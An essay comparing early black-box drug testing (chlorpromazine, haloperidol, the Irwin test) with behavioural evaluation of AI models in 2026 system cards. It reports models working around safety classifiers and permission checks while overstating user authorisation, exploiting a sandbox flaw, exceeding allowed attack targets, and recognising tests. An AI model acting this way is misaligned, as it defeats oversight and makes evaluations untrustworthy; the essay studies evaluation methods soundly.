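# Testing by behaviour alone in early neuropharmacology and in AI evaluation

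## What it means to test a drug or an AI model as a black box

Black-box testing means learning about a system only from what goes in and what comes out, without an account of what happens in between. In the 1950s, pharmacologists largely tested drugs that act on the brain this way. They gave a substance to animals, then to patients, and recorded what changed. Chlorpromazine, the first modern antipsychotic, was in wide use years before anyone could explain its effect. Developers of large AI models still rely mostly on a similar procedure. They give a model inputs, record its outputs, and use that record to decide whether to release it.

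Whether AI evaluation is truly analogous to behavioural drug testing matters because a decision to release a model is a forecast. The developer has seen how the model responds to a limited set of test inputs and must judge how it will respond to many people who will ask other things. If drug testers were making the same kind of forecast, their seventy years of experience should give developers some idea of how often such forecasts fail, which harms they miss, and whether it helps to look inside the black box. If the likeness is superficial, the same history could make AI tests seem more rigorous than they are.

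### The basic terms

Black-box methods remained in use after the 1950s. Jonathan Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt*, quotes the package insert for the wakefulness drug modafinil: "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." Regulators approved the drug, and doctors prescribe it, because of what it does. The AI counterpart is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which testers count a model's right and wrong answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, define this kind of study formally. They treat the model as a function *f* that turns any possible input *x* into an output *f*(*x*). The tester chooses a finite set *D* of inputs and observes *f*(*x*) for each *x* in *D*. The tester can only infer how the model behaves on inputs outside *D*. A drug trial has the same structure, with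 the enrolled patients in place of *D*.

A mechanism consists of the parts and causal steps inside a system that produce an effect. Aspirin, for example, blocks an enzyme that the body uses to make prostaglandins, substances that promote pain and inflammation. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes medical image classifiers that use a shortcut. They have learned to respond to non-medical information in the image that happened to accompany the diagnosis in their training data. As long as that information and the diagnosis occur together, their answers look the same as those of a network that has learned to recognise the disease.

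A side effect is an unintended effect of a drug or of a change to a model. Many antipsychotic drugs, for example, cause stiffness and tremor. Making an AI model more concise may also make it seem less expert, an example that *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work.

Behavioural evaluation means testing an AI model by its outputs and actions alone. It includes benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The closest equivalent in pharmacology is the trial-and-error screen, where experimenters give new substances to mice and keep those that help without obvious harm. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal activity and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The comparable work in pharmacology is a binding study, which identifies the receptors a drug attaches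 to. Receptors are proteins on cells that bind drugs or natural signalling molecules. *Behavioral and Mechanistic*, a blog post by a professional red-teamer, describes a well-known AI case. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside one of their models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its usual maximum, the model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects.

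That case also shows a difference from the 1950s, when pharmacologists had almost no means of observing a drug at work in a living brain. Anyone who holds a model's weights in 2026 can read and change any number in it, and has some tools for working out what the numbers do. These tools are limited. A survey by Barez and colleagues reports that researchers can extract millions of features from a model's activity, but that many of these may have no effect on what the model does. Most methods for tracing a computation account for only a single token (a word or piece of a word), while the behaviours that worry people unfold over long stretches of text. Even confirming a mechanism by experiment does not guarantee control over the behaviour. The survey also calls the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". Evaluators outside the company can often only send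 the model prompts, in which case they cannot use these tools.

### Two mappings

People who compare drugs with AI often switch between two analogies. In the first, the AI model is the drug and its users are the patients, so tests have to predict harm to people. In the second, the model is the animal or the brain, and the drug is something a person does to it, such as prompting, fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples), or steering (adding to or removing from the model's internal activity while it runs).

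| In pharmacology | First mapping: the model is the drug | Second mapping: the model is the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | The AI model | A prompt, fine-tuning or steering |
| Patient or animal | The people who use the model | The AI model |
| Dose | How much and how long people use it | Strength of steering, amount of training |
| Side effect | Unintended harm to users | Unintended change in the model's behaviour |

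Steering is the clearest example of the second mapping because it has a dose. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a dose–response curve with a point at which the behaviour flips, a useful range, and a point of collapse. Ong and colleagues then measured side effects systematically. They listed 67 behaviours, steered three small open-weight models towards or away from most of them, one at a time, and had a separate model score every output on all 67. Each steered behaviour changed roughly 22 to 33 others. The typical significant change was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but steering in random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. One trade-off, between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation, so the effects were less varied than their number suggests.

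The same experiment provides early, tentative evidence that looking inside a model helps predict the side effects of steering it. A common shortcut is to compare two steering directions and assume that similar ones have similar effects. This explained at most 23% of the variation, partly because a measure of similarity gives the same forecast whichever of the two behaviours is steered. Where two behaviours each had a significant effect on the other, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues did better with a method that uses the unsteered model's internal activity to estimate how a change at one layer will affect later ones. For the large side effects that it flagged, the method correctly forecast whether the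 behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases.

None of this tells a developer whether users will come to harm, which is the question in the first mapping. The mappings also differ in what is unknown. A chemist in the 1950s knew the structure of the molecule but not how the brain worked. Similarly, in the second mapping, the developer knows exactly what prompt or training data went in but not how the model works. In the first mapping, where the model is the drug, the developer understands neither the drug nor the people it acts on. *Behavioral and Mechanistic* groups "a drug, a brain, and an AI model" together as systems that researchers can observe and intervene on but cannot see into directly. That description fits a brain and partly fits a model, but a drug is usually the only one of the three whose structure is fully known. Each later section states which mapping it uses.

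### Earlier comparisons

Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, published the first version of his essay in July 2019. He uses "intellectual debt" to mean what people take on when they use an answer that works before they know why it works. His main example is aspirin, which he dates to 1897 and says was not explained until 1995. The second date depends on what counts as an explanation, since the pharmacologist John Vane had shown in 1971 that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins. Zittrain argues that machine learning also produces answers before explanations, and extends the habit from drugs to almost everything.

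Zittrain accepts the use of answers that nobody can yet explain, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. But he has three worries about leaving answers unexplained. First, without a theory it is hard to predict how a system will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photo of a cat, invisibly to the human eye, so that Google's image recogniser labelled it guacamole. Second, as drugs with unknown mechanisms multiply, the number of tests needed to rule out bad combinations grows exponentially, and in practice these combinations are discovered when patients fall ill. Automated systems can also interact badly, as when the pricing rules of two Amazon sellers drove the price of a used book about flies above $1.7 million. Third, he fears that research will shift from seeking explanations to seeking only answers. He proposes a public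 "balance sheet" of the places where society relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which to explain first. The comparison between drugs and AI holds better for interactions than for the doctored photo, because people design inputs to make AI models fail, whereas nobody alters patients to make a drug fail.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in Hanover in February 2025, where 29 invited researchers repeatedly used drug development as a model for testing AI. Bürger and colleagues accept the analogy's central point that a trial can establish that something works without full knowledge of the mechanism. But a drug has a stable chemical composition, while an AI system may change after its test through software updates, retraining, new kinds of data, or the way a clinic adapts to it. They therefore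 recommend the analogy only as a heuristic. This is the considered opinion of a small group and was not tested by experiment, though the difference they describe between drugs and AI systems is clear.

A company that wants approval for a health product usually has to show biological plausibility, meaning an argument that ties its clinical results to a known causal pathway. The maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, for example, might show how its light signal tracks blood flow. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes a matching requirement for AI systems that give health advice, and above all mental health support. The developer would have to show that its ways of specifying the system's values, training the system towards them, and overseeing it in use are together consistent with safe outcomes, and would back this with evidence from before and after release.

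Williams and colleagues concede that the two standards are not symmetrical, because biological plausibility rests on a mature pharmacology and the science of alignment is far less developed. The standards also differ in what they examine. Biological plausibility concerns what happens inside the body, while two of the three parts of alignment plausibility concern how people build and monitor the system. Williams and colleagues based the three parts on the ethical codes, training and supervision that society relies on to trust human therapists. A developer might therefore satisfy much of the standard without knowing what goes on inside the model.

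### Three tests of the analogy

A list of similarities cannot show whether an analogy is sound. Ratti and Zuchowski use the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between a positive analogy, the properties that two things share, and a negative analogy, the properties that one of them lacks or has in a different form. In 1785 Thomas Reid listed real similarities between Earth and Mars and argued from them that Mars might well have living creatures. Ratti and Zuchowski think the comparison between medicine and AI cannot support that sort of prediction. They start from a 2019 article by Alex John London, who held that validation matters more than explanation, and conclude that medicine can offer AI a research strategy whose value depends on its results.

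Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish reliability under test conditions from reliability in a new setting. A well-run drug trial records the treatment, the population and the outcome, so that a doctor can judge whether the next patient is similar enough for the result to apply. An AI developer can record comparable facts about data, users and equipment, but the model may still fail without warning in a new setting. A classifier that learned to recognise COVID-19 from its early symptoms would get worse as the virus mutated, and its owners could anticipate this only if they knew which symptoms it relied on. The relevant property of a test is its predictive validity, meaning how well its results forecast what happens in real use, whatever the reason.

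Behavioural tests of drugs and of AI models can both miss harms that are rare or that depend on an unusual combination of circumstances. Some failures of AI tests look different, because a drug cannot be trained on a test or detect one. Barez and colleagues note that even one copy of a benchmark in a model's training data can inflate its score, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. If such failures are common, judging AI tests by the record of drug testing will overstate their reliability.

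**Does knowledge of mechanism change verdicts in the same way?** An explanation of mechanism counts here only if it can change a decision. Medicine is divided on the value of such evidence. Ratti and Zuchowski describe the evidence-based medicine movement as playing down evidence about mechanisms, and other scholars as defending it. For AI, Barez and colleagues think several tasks require examining a model's internals. One is verifying that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. The analogy holds on this point if a finding about a model's internals can lead a developer to hold back a model with good behavioural results, much as a finding about a receptor can lead a regulator to decide against a drug that had looked safe in patients.

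## Chlorpromazine and a 2026 model release, compared step by step

Chlorpromazine moved from surgery into psychiatry in 1952 because of what doctors saw it do to patients. Over the following years, drug companies developed routine animal tests based on that kind of observation. In the first mapping, which treats the AI model as the drug, the matching steps are training a model, running a set of behavioural tests on it, and releasing it to the public.

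### How doctors found chlorpromazine

In the early 1940s, Paul Charpentier's team at the French company Rhône-Poulenc was looking for a synthetic malaria treatment because the war had cut off supplies of the bark that contains quinine. They worked with phenothiazines, a family of compounds from the German dye industry. These failed against malaria, but some worked as antihistamines. Henri Laborit, a French navy surgeon stationed in North Africa, added one to a "lytic cocktail" that he gave patients to reduce shock and anxiety during and after operations. He kept looking for something more potent and came to a related compound, 4560 RP, later called chlorpromazine (Lyman and McCutcheon, 2025, *Antipsychotic drugs at 75*).

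Laborit's patients became relaxed and emotionally detached but stayed conscious. On 13 February 1952, he and two colleagues reported that chlorpromazine produced a slight tendency to sleep and, above all, "disinterest" in the patient's surroundings. They suggested that psychiatrists might find a use for it. Asylum doctors already had sedatives, which made agitated patients easier to manage but did not treat the psychosis. They did not have a drug that detached patients from their surroundings while leaving them conscious.

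Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker, psychiatrists at the Sainte-Anne hospital in Paris, then gave psychiatric patients chlorpromazine without the rest of the cocktail. Their first case was a 57-year-old labourer whose mania had led him to attack strangers at random. After three weeks on the drug he had fully recovered. One recovery is weak evidence, since episodes of mania often end without treatment, but many similar cases followed. Researchers did not link the drug's effect to dopamine until the 1970s.

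### The conditioned avoidance test

Drug companies could not rank a hundred new compounds by a surgeon's impression of patients' disinterest. They needed something a technician could count, and the conditioned avoidance test, which dates from the 1950s, provided it.

The experimenter puts a rat in a box with two compartments joined by an open doorway. A tone sounds, and shortly afterwards an electric shock runs through the floor. After some training, the rat crosses to the other compartment when it hears the tone and so misses the shock, which counts as avoidance. Crossing only once the shock has started counts as escape, and staying in place counts as an escape failure. The experimenter then gives the rat a drug and counts all three outcomes again.

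At the right dose, rats on chlorpromazine or a similar drug stop avoiding the shock but still escape it. Barbiturates and most other sedatives suppress avoidance only at doses that also suppress escape. The escape count therefore serves as a control. A rat that runs as soon as the shock begins can evidently feel pain and move, so heavy sedation or paralysis cannot explain why it ignored the tone. Pharmacologists took the loss of avoidance without the loss of escape as the mark of an antipsychotic, because the known antipsychotics produced it and most other drugs did not. This pattern also somewhat resembles what Laborit saw, since the animal is awake and able to act but no longer responds to the warning.

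The test has high predictive validity, and drug developers still use it. Its construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it is said to measure, is low or absent. Nobody thinks a rat crossing the box has a form of psychosis, and drugs pass the test by weakening a normal act of self-protection. Although pharmacologists built the test around chlorpromazine, it also detects some drugs that act in other ways, so it is less circular than it looks.

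A bigger weakness is that the result depends on the apparatus. In a variant called the Sidman procedure, the animal gets no warning tone and has to keep responding to postpone the shocks. Antipsychotics then suppress avoidance and escape at almost the same doses, while benzodiazepines, sedatives such as Valium, suppress only avoidance. A laboratory that had only the Sidman apparatus and applied the usual rule would have classed Valium as an antipsychotic and rejected chlorpromazine.

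### Janssen's screen

Paul Janssen, the Belgian doctor and chemist who founded the drug company Janssen, ran a broader kind of screen. He described it in an interview with the psychiatrist and historian David Healy, published as *Paul Janssen*. His laboratory made new compounds, injected them into animals and used a small battery of tests to see which known drug, such as morphine or atropine, each one acted like.

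This process produced haloperidol, one of the most widely used antipsychotics, in the 1950s. A friend had persuaded Janssen that the painkiller pethidine worked only after the brain had converted it into something else. The theory was wrong, but the compound he designed from it, R951, was a few hundred times as potent as pethidine in mice. Lengthening one side chain gave R1187. Animals given R1187 briefly behaved as if they had received morphine, and then as if they had received chlorpromazine.

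Janssen already hoped to find a drug that would counteract amphetamine. He had seen racing cyclists develop hallucinations and delusions after taking very large doses of it, and their symptoms looked to him like paranoid schizophrenia. R1187 did counteract amphetamine in animals, so his chemists altered the molecule to strengthen that effect and remove the resemblance to morphine, which led to R1625, or haloperidol. The laboratory numbered its compounds in order, so R1625 came 674 compounds after R951.

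Janssen's screen was a black-box method, but he chose its tests using a guess, based on the cyclists, about which animal behaviour might correspond to psychosis in a person. The guess concerned only symptoms, not receptors, but it was enough to direct several years of chemistry.

The tests on people were informal. Psychiatrists in Liège left the first ampoules on a shelf for six months, until an assistant gave 10 mg to a severely agitated young man at three in the morning. The assistant was very impressed and telephoned Janssen. Jean Bobon, a psychiatrist at Liège, tried 5 mg on about 50 agitated patients. Janssen then recruited eight of the best-known psychiatrists in Europe, none of whom knew about the others. When they met after six months, all eight had formed the same impression of the drug. Janssen thought this was too unlikely to be a coincidence and ended the clinical investigation.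 The agreement makes it unlikely that one doctor's quirks explained the result, but a shared expectation could still have done so, because all eight knew what they were giving and none compared it blind with anything else.

An American trial had the opposite result. By Janssen's account, the psychiatrist Herman Denber left a nurse to give haloperidol to ten long-term patients who responded to no treatment, then reported that the drug did not work in Americans. Janssen said this was why hardly anyone in the United States used it between 1960 and 1964. This is one party's memory of an old dispute, but observers who don't know how a drug works have little to judge it by except their patients, and an unusual group of patients can reverse their conclusion.

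### Dews's pigeons

In 1955 Peter Dews, a pharmacologist at Harvard, showed that the test situation alone can do the same. He trained pigeons to peck a disc for grain under two schedules. On one, grain came after every 50 pecks. On the other, it came for the first peck after 15 minutes, however often the bird had pecked in the meantime. He then injected the birds with a range of doses of pentobarbital, a barbiturate sedative. At roughly 1 to 2 mg per bird, the drug raised the rate of pecking on the 50-peck schedule and lowered it on the 15-minute schedule.

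Whether pentobarbital makes a pigeon more or less active therefore depends on the schedule. The effect varied with dose and schedule in a way that other laboratories could reproduce, and Dews established it without knowing what the drug did to a nerve cell. His experiment is good evidence that black-box methods can yield real laws of behaviour. It also shows that a drug's effect in one situation may not hold in another.

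### How Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1

AI developers report their tests of a new model in a system card, which they publish at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model weights. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic tests Mythos to find out what the model can do, and Fable to find out what the public will encounter.

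Most of the tests work like a drug screen, and testers compare the new model's scores with those of earlier models.

| Test | What testers put in | Comparison | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, single message | One request for something harmful | Recent Claude models | Undesirable answers somewhat more often |
| Harmful requests, conversation | A series of messages | Mythos 5 | About the same overall |
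| Malicious agent tasks | Requests to misuse a model that writes code or operates a computer | Recent Claude models | Similar rate of refusal |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads | Earlier Claude models | Most robust so far on an outside benchmark |
| Automated behavioural audit | Scenarios in which the model could misbehave | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than the other two |
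| Factual questions | Questions to answer from memory | Mythos 5 | More right and more wrong answers, because it abstained less |

Other developers' tests follow the same pattern, and some are as contrived as a shock box. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a broken search tool to check whether the model deceives users. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built another test to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

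An AI evaluation can include far more runs than an experiment in any animal laboratory. OpenAI also ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks drawn from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks came from real work, the simulation is closer to a forecast of ordinary use than invented scenarios would be, at least for users who resemble OpenAI's staff.

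Janssen's staff watched the animals themselves, whereas an AI model now scores many of the transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how a judge rated each audit transcript for the later Mythos 5.2 from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, including whether the model had recognised the test and acted on that. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 also contains a review by Claude of the alignment assessment, which examines whether the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. People still run and grade some of the biological tests.

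Some findings came from ordinary use, much as Laborit's did. When Anthropic staff used Mythos 5.1 before release, monitoring showed it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

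Dews's lesson applies to several of these results. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better, both in single messages and in conversations, when testers added the safety instructions that it receives on Anthropic's public website. The biosecurity group SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides a clearer case. It covers several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. One early version, with its outer layer of classifiers switched off, rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading screening, while versions with full production safeguards refused every time. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore has no single response to such requests, just as pentobarbital has no single effect on pecking. AI testers can isolate the cause more easily than Dews could, since they can switch one safeguard off and leave everything else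 exactly as it was.

### From results to a decision

Based on its biological tests, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, as a CB-2 model could. It therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Because the model had stronger hacking skills, however, Anthropic set its filters to leave a wider margin of safety and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

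Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reasoned much as Janssen had. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biological tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so it put the new model in the same class and gave it the same biological safeguards. Asking which known model a new one acts like is quick and often sensible, but small gains in capability from one model to the next can add up to a large gain across the series. Drug researchers had a fixed comparison. Chlorpromazine was still the reference drug in a landmark 1988 trial of clozapine, whereas Anthropic released the successor to Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

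Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, makes a similar complaint about that successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. In one trial of Mythos 5.2, people worked on biological problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the submitted work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he asks what score would have changed that conclusion.

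This trial is closer to a drug trial than almost anything else in a system card, because it measures what happens to people who are given the model. Like Delay and Deniker's first cases, it had no control group, so its figures depend on opinions about how people would have done without the model.

Anthropic has also set aside one of its own thresholds. In a test of whether a model can run a covert influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and partly because the targets were simulated people. The second reason is a doubt about construct validity. Pharmacologists could accept the same doubt about the avoidance test because they had seen it identify drugs that later worked in patients.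 A new AI test has no such record, so its designers have less basis for either trusting or dismissing a result they find implausible.

In one part of its overall risk assessment, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but still released the model.

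Test results can also change the product before release. SecureBio gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. After it reported the missing refusals, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Janssen's chemists likewise altered R1187 after seeing its effects on animals, but haloperidol then had to work in patients, which was a separate test from the one that had guided the chemistry. The updated model's refusals are weaker evidence because they came in the same test that exposed the fault, and the repair might cover little beyond requests of that kind.

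### Where the steps correspond

The two procedures are most alike in using a battery of tests and a known substance or model for comparison, and least alike in how they treat dose. A pharmacologist can say how many milligrams produce an effect and how many more produce harm. For an AI model, exposure might mean messages, hours or months of use, and developers have no agreed unit for it. A test with several messages in a row lasts longer than a single question, but it is still a poor guide to what happens when someone talks to the model every night for a year. Without a unit, nobody can plot harm against exposure or state a margin of safety.

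Drug tests and AI tests also differ in their subjects. An experimenter gives a drug to a rat, which stands in for the patient, and watches how the rat behaves. Most AI tests have no stand-in for the user, and testers judge the model by its own output. The exceptions are the biological trials with human participants and, in part, tests with simulated users.

AI testers can copy a model and restart it from exactly the same state as often as they like, which pharmacologists could never do with an animal. A rat that has learned what the tone means cannot unlearn it for the next experiment. However, a thousand reruns only show how much one model's behaviour varies, whereas a trial with a thousand patients shows how much individuals differ.

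| Element | Drug testing in the 1950s | AI model release in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | A numbered substance, such as R1625 | A version of a model with a stated set of safeguards |
| Dose | Milligrams | *Empty: no agreed unit* |
| Control group | Animals without the drug, or on a known drug; often missing in early work on patients | An earlier model on the same tests |
| Observer | An experimenter, nurse or psychiatrist | A human expert, or an AI model that scores transcripts |
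| Test battery | Conditioned avoidance, counteracting amphetamine, likeness to known drugs | Harmful requests, agent tasks, audits, factual questions |
| Test subject | A rat, a pigeon or a patient | *Mostly empty: a few trials with people, some simulated users* |
| Exact rerun | *Empty: no animal returns to its earlier state* | A fresh copy of the model for every run |

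## The Irwin test and GPT-4o's flattery, or how well behavioural tests predict side effects

The avoidance test and Janssen's battery helped drug companies find effects they wanted. Before giving a new compound to its first human volunteers, a company also has to look for effects it does not want. For the nervous system, a trained observer still usually does this by watching and handling rats, following a procedure that the pharmacologist Samuel Irwin published in 1968. In the first mapping, where the AI model is the drug, the counterpart is the set of checks a developer runs on a model before release. Researchers in both fields have compared the results of these tests with what happened afterwards, so there is some direct evidence of how well they predict side effects.

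### The Irwin test and its successor

The observer first watches the rat in its home cage, then moves it to an unfamiliar space to see how it explores, and finally picks it up to test its reflexes and take its temperature. Derakhchan, Rockley and colleagues describe this sequence in *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* (2026) and add that the observer should not know which animals received the drug.

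*Ultramicronized N-Palmitoylethanolamine Supplementation for Long-Lasting, Low-Dosed Morphine Antinociception* describes a version of the Irwin test in which the observer checks 26 items, including grooming, startle, muscle tone, breathing and convulsions. For some signs, such as tremor or bulging eyes, the observer records only whether they are present. Most others get a score on the observer's own scale, for example from 0 to +4. The observer infers sedation from a combination of less movement, a weaker startle, drooping eyelids and less response to handling.

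The Irwin test uses small groups of animals. *Physical Properties and Effect in a Battery of Safety Pharmacology Models* reports a typical design, in which six rats per dose are scored one, two and four hours after treatment. With three doses and an untreated group, this takes 24 animals. *Assessing the predictive value of safety pharmacology studies*, a summary by NC3Rs, the British national centre for reducing and replacing animal experiments, also gives 24 as the usual number per compound. A company may test up to ten compounds this way to find one candidate drug.

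The functional observational battery is a later, more standardised form of the Irwin test, and the two overlap so much that companies treat them as largely interchangeable. Both appear in S7A, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. The American regulator published it as *S7A Safety Pharmacology Studies for Human Pharmaceuticals* (2001). S7A sets out a "core battery" of tests on the heart and circulation, the lungs, and the central nervous system. For the nervous system, companies should assess movement, behaviour, coordination, reflexes and body temperature, usually after a single dose. The guideline gives the functional observational battery and a modified Irwin test as examples of how to do this.

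Under S7A, companies choosing their studies should consider which receptors a compound binds to and what related drugs have done. But an observer can take every reading in the core nervous-system test from outside the animal, without knowing how the compound works. More than seventy years after chlorpromazine, this black-box method is still the most common way to look for side effects on the nervous system, according to Derakhchan and colleagues.

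### What the test predicts

For decades nobody checked whether the Irwin test predicts the complaints people most often have when they first take a new drug. Five companies eventually pooled their records on 141 compounds they had tested in both rodents and people, and NC3Rs anonymised the data. *The predictive value of the rodent neurofunctional assessment* (Mead, Amouzadeh and colleagues, 2016) used these records to examine the five most common complaints in first-in-human trials: headache, nausea, dizziness, pain, and fatigue or sleepiness.

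NC3Rs' *Animal models for CNS safety pharmacology under the spotlight* describes two tests of whether findings in rodents predict side effects in humans. One looked at whether any abnormal finding in the rodents made a human complaint more likely, and the other at whether a matching sign did. The matching sign was eating less or gaining less weight for nausea, and moving or rearing less for dizziness. For fatigue, it could be a weaker grip, less arousal or a hunched posture. Neither kind of finding predicted the human complaints, even when rodents and people had equivalent exposure to the drug.

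Irwin's test was never meant to detect headaches, which a rat cannot report. Its failure to predict fatigue is harder to excuse, because the observer scores movement, arousal and muscle strength. These five complaints rarely stop a drug's development, and the events that might were too rare among the 141 compounds for Mead and colleagues to analyse. Their result is therefore evidence that the test predicts common, mostly mild complaints poorly, but it does not settle whether the test predicts dangerous ones.

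Seizures are a dangerous side effect that safety studies can miss. Derakhchan and colleagues cite a Japanese review in which about 75% of the compounds that caused seizures in people had produced no convulsions in the earlier safety studies. A seizure is abnormal electrical activity in the brain and does not always show in behaviour, so even a careful observer may see nothing. Companies do not routinely record the brain's electrical activity at this stage.

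The test also seldom affects decisions. Sillito, Sutherland and colleagues (2025), in *Rodent home cage monitoring for preclinical safety pharmacology assessment*, cite a review of 104 sets of studies that companies had assembled before a first human trial. In 78% of them, the Irwin test or its successor showed no effect on the nervous system. A survey of industry practice found the same in about 62%. Many of these compounds may have been harmless to the brain, so a clean result is not necessarily a failure. But in both the review and the survey, positive findings had no obvious influence on the assessment of risk. Developers expect a drug meant to act on the brain to change a rat's behaviour, so they tend to attribute the change to the drug's known action.

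### A worked example

For *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, Monticello and colleagues (2017) built a database of 182 molecules with results from both animals and early human trials. The animal studies had flagged 48% of the human effects (sensitivity) and cleared 84% of the cases without a human effect (specificity). The database covers animal toxicology for all organ systems, so these figures do not measure the Irwin test alone.

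If 200 of 1,000 cases involve a real effect in humans, the animal studies would detect 48% of those 200 and wrongly flag 16% of the other 800.

| | Effect in humans | No effect in humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies flag it | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| Animal studies are clean | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tests miss more than half of the real effects, and more than half of their warnings are false. Yet 672 of the 776 cases with a clean result, or about 87%, show no effect in humans, close to the 86% that Monticello and colleagues found. They conclude that an absence of toxicity in animals strongly predicts its absence in the clinic. The example suggests a more modest conclusion, because declaring every case safe without any tests would have been right 80% of the time, and a clean result raises that by about seven percentage points.

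*A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) avoids this problem by using likelihood ratios, which do not depend on how common an effect is. The positive ratio divides the rate of correct warnings by the rate of false ones, here 0.48 / 0.16 = 3. For a clean result, the corresponding ratio is 0.84 / 0.52, or about 1.6. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information, and researchers usually call a ratio above 10 strong.

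Liu and Fan calculated these ratios for 7,565 drugs. For most kinds of effect, the ratio for a negative animal result was close to 1. The ratios for a positive result were low for nervous-system and psychiatric effects, and fatigue was among the worst predicted effects. Psychiatric effects made up 5.4% of the recorded effects of small-molecule drugs in humans but less than 1% of those in animals. Liu and Fan had to estimate the number of true negatives, since nobody looks for every possible effect of every drug, but their finding on fatigue agrees with that of Mead and colleagues.

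### Recording rats day and night

An observer who scores a rat at one, two and four hours sees little of its day. Rats are most active at night, when observers are usually absent. Sillito and colleagues tested whether this matters, using three compounds that had passed the modified Irwin test but failed later. One was an antimalarial that caused a seizure in a volunteer after a single dose. Another, which acts on a glutamate receptor, caused anxiety and hallucinations in people. The third was a candidate drug for Parkinson's disease that its developer dropped after serious effects in other preclinical tests.

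Each rat carried a chip under its skin. Antennae beneath the cage read the chip's position and temperature about once a second, and an infrared camera filmed from the side. The rats lived in groups of three in their ordinary cages. After three days of baseline recording, each rat received one dose of a compound or an inactive liquid, and recording continued for another five days. The study used 72 rats, with six at each dose of each compound, as in the standard test.

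All three compounds had effects that the original tests had missed. At 50 mg/kg, a dose that had looked harmless in the Irwin test, the antimalarial made rats move less during the first night. At 150 mg/kg, the effect lasted five more nights. The Parkinson's compound made rats more active by day, as the earlier tests had shown, and then less active at night. At the two higher doses, this night-time effect lasted several nights. The glutamate compound made rats overactive on the first night, and some of its largest effects fell in a 20-hour gap between two of the original observations.

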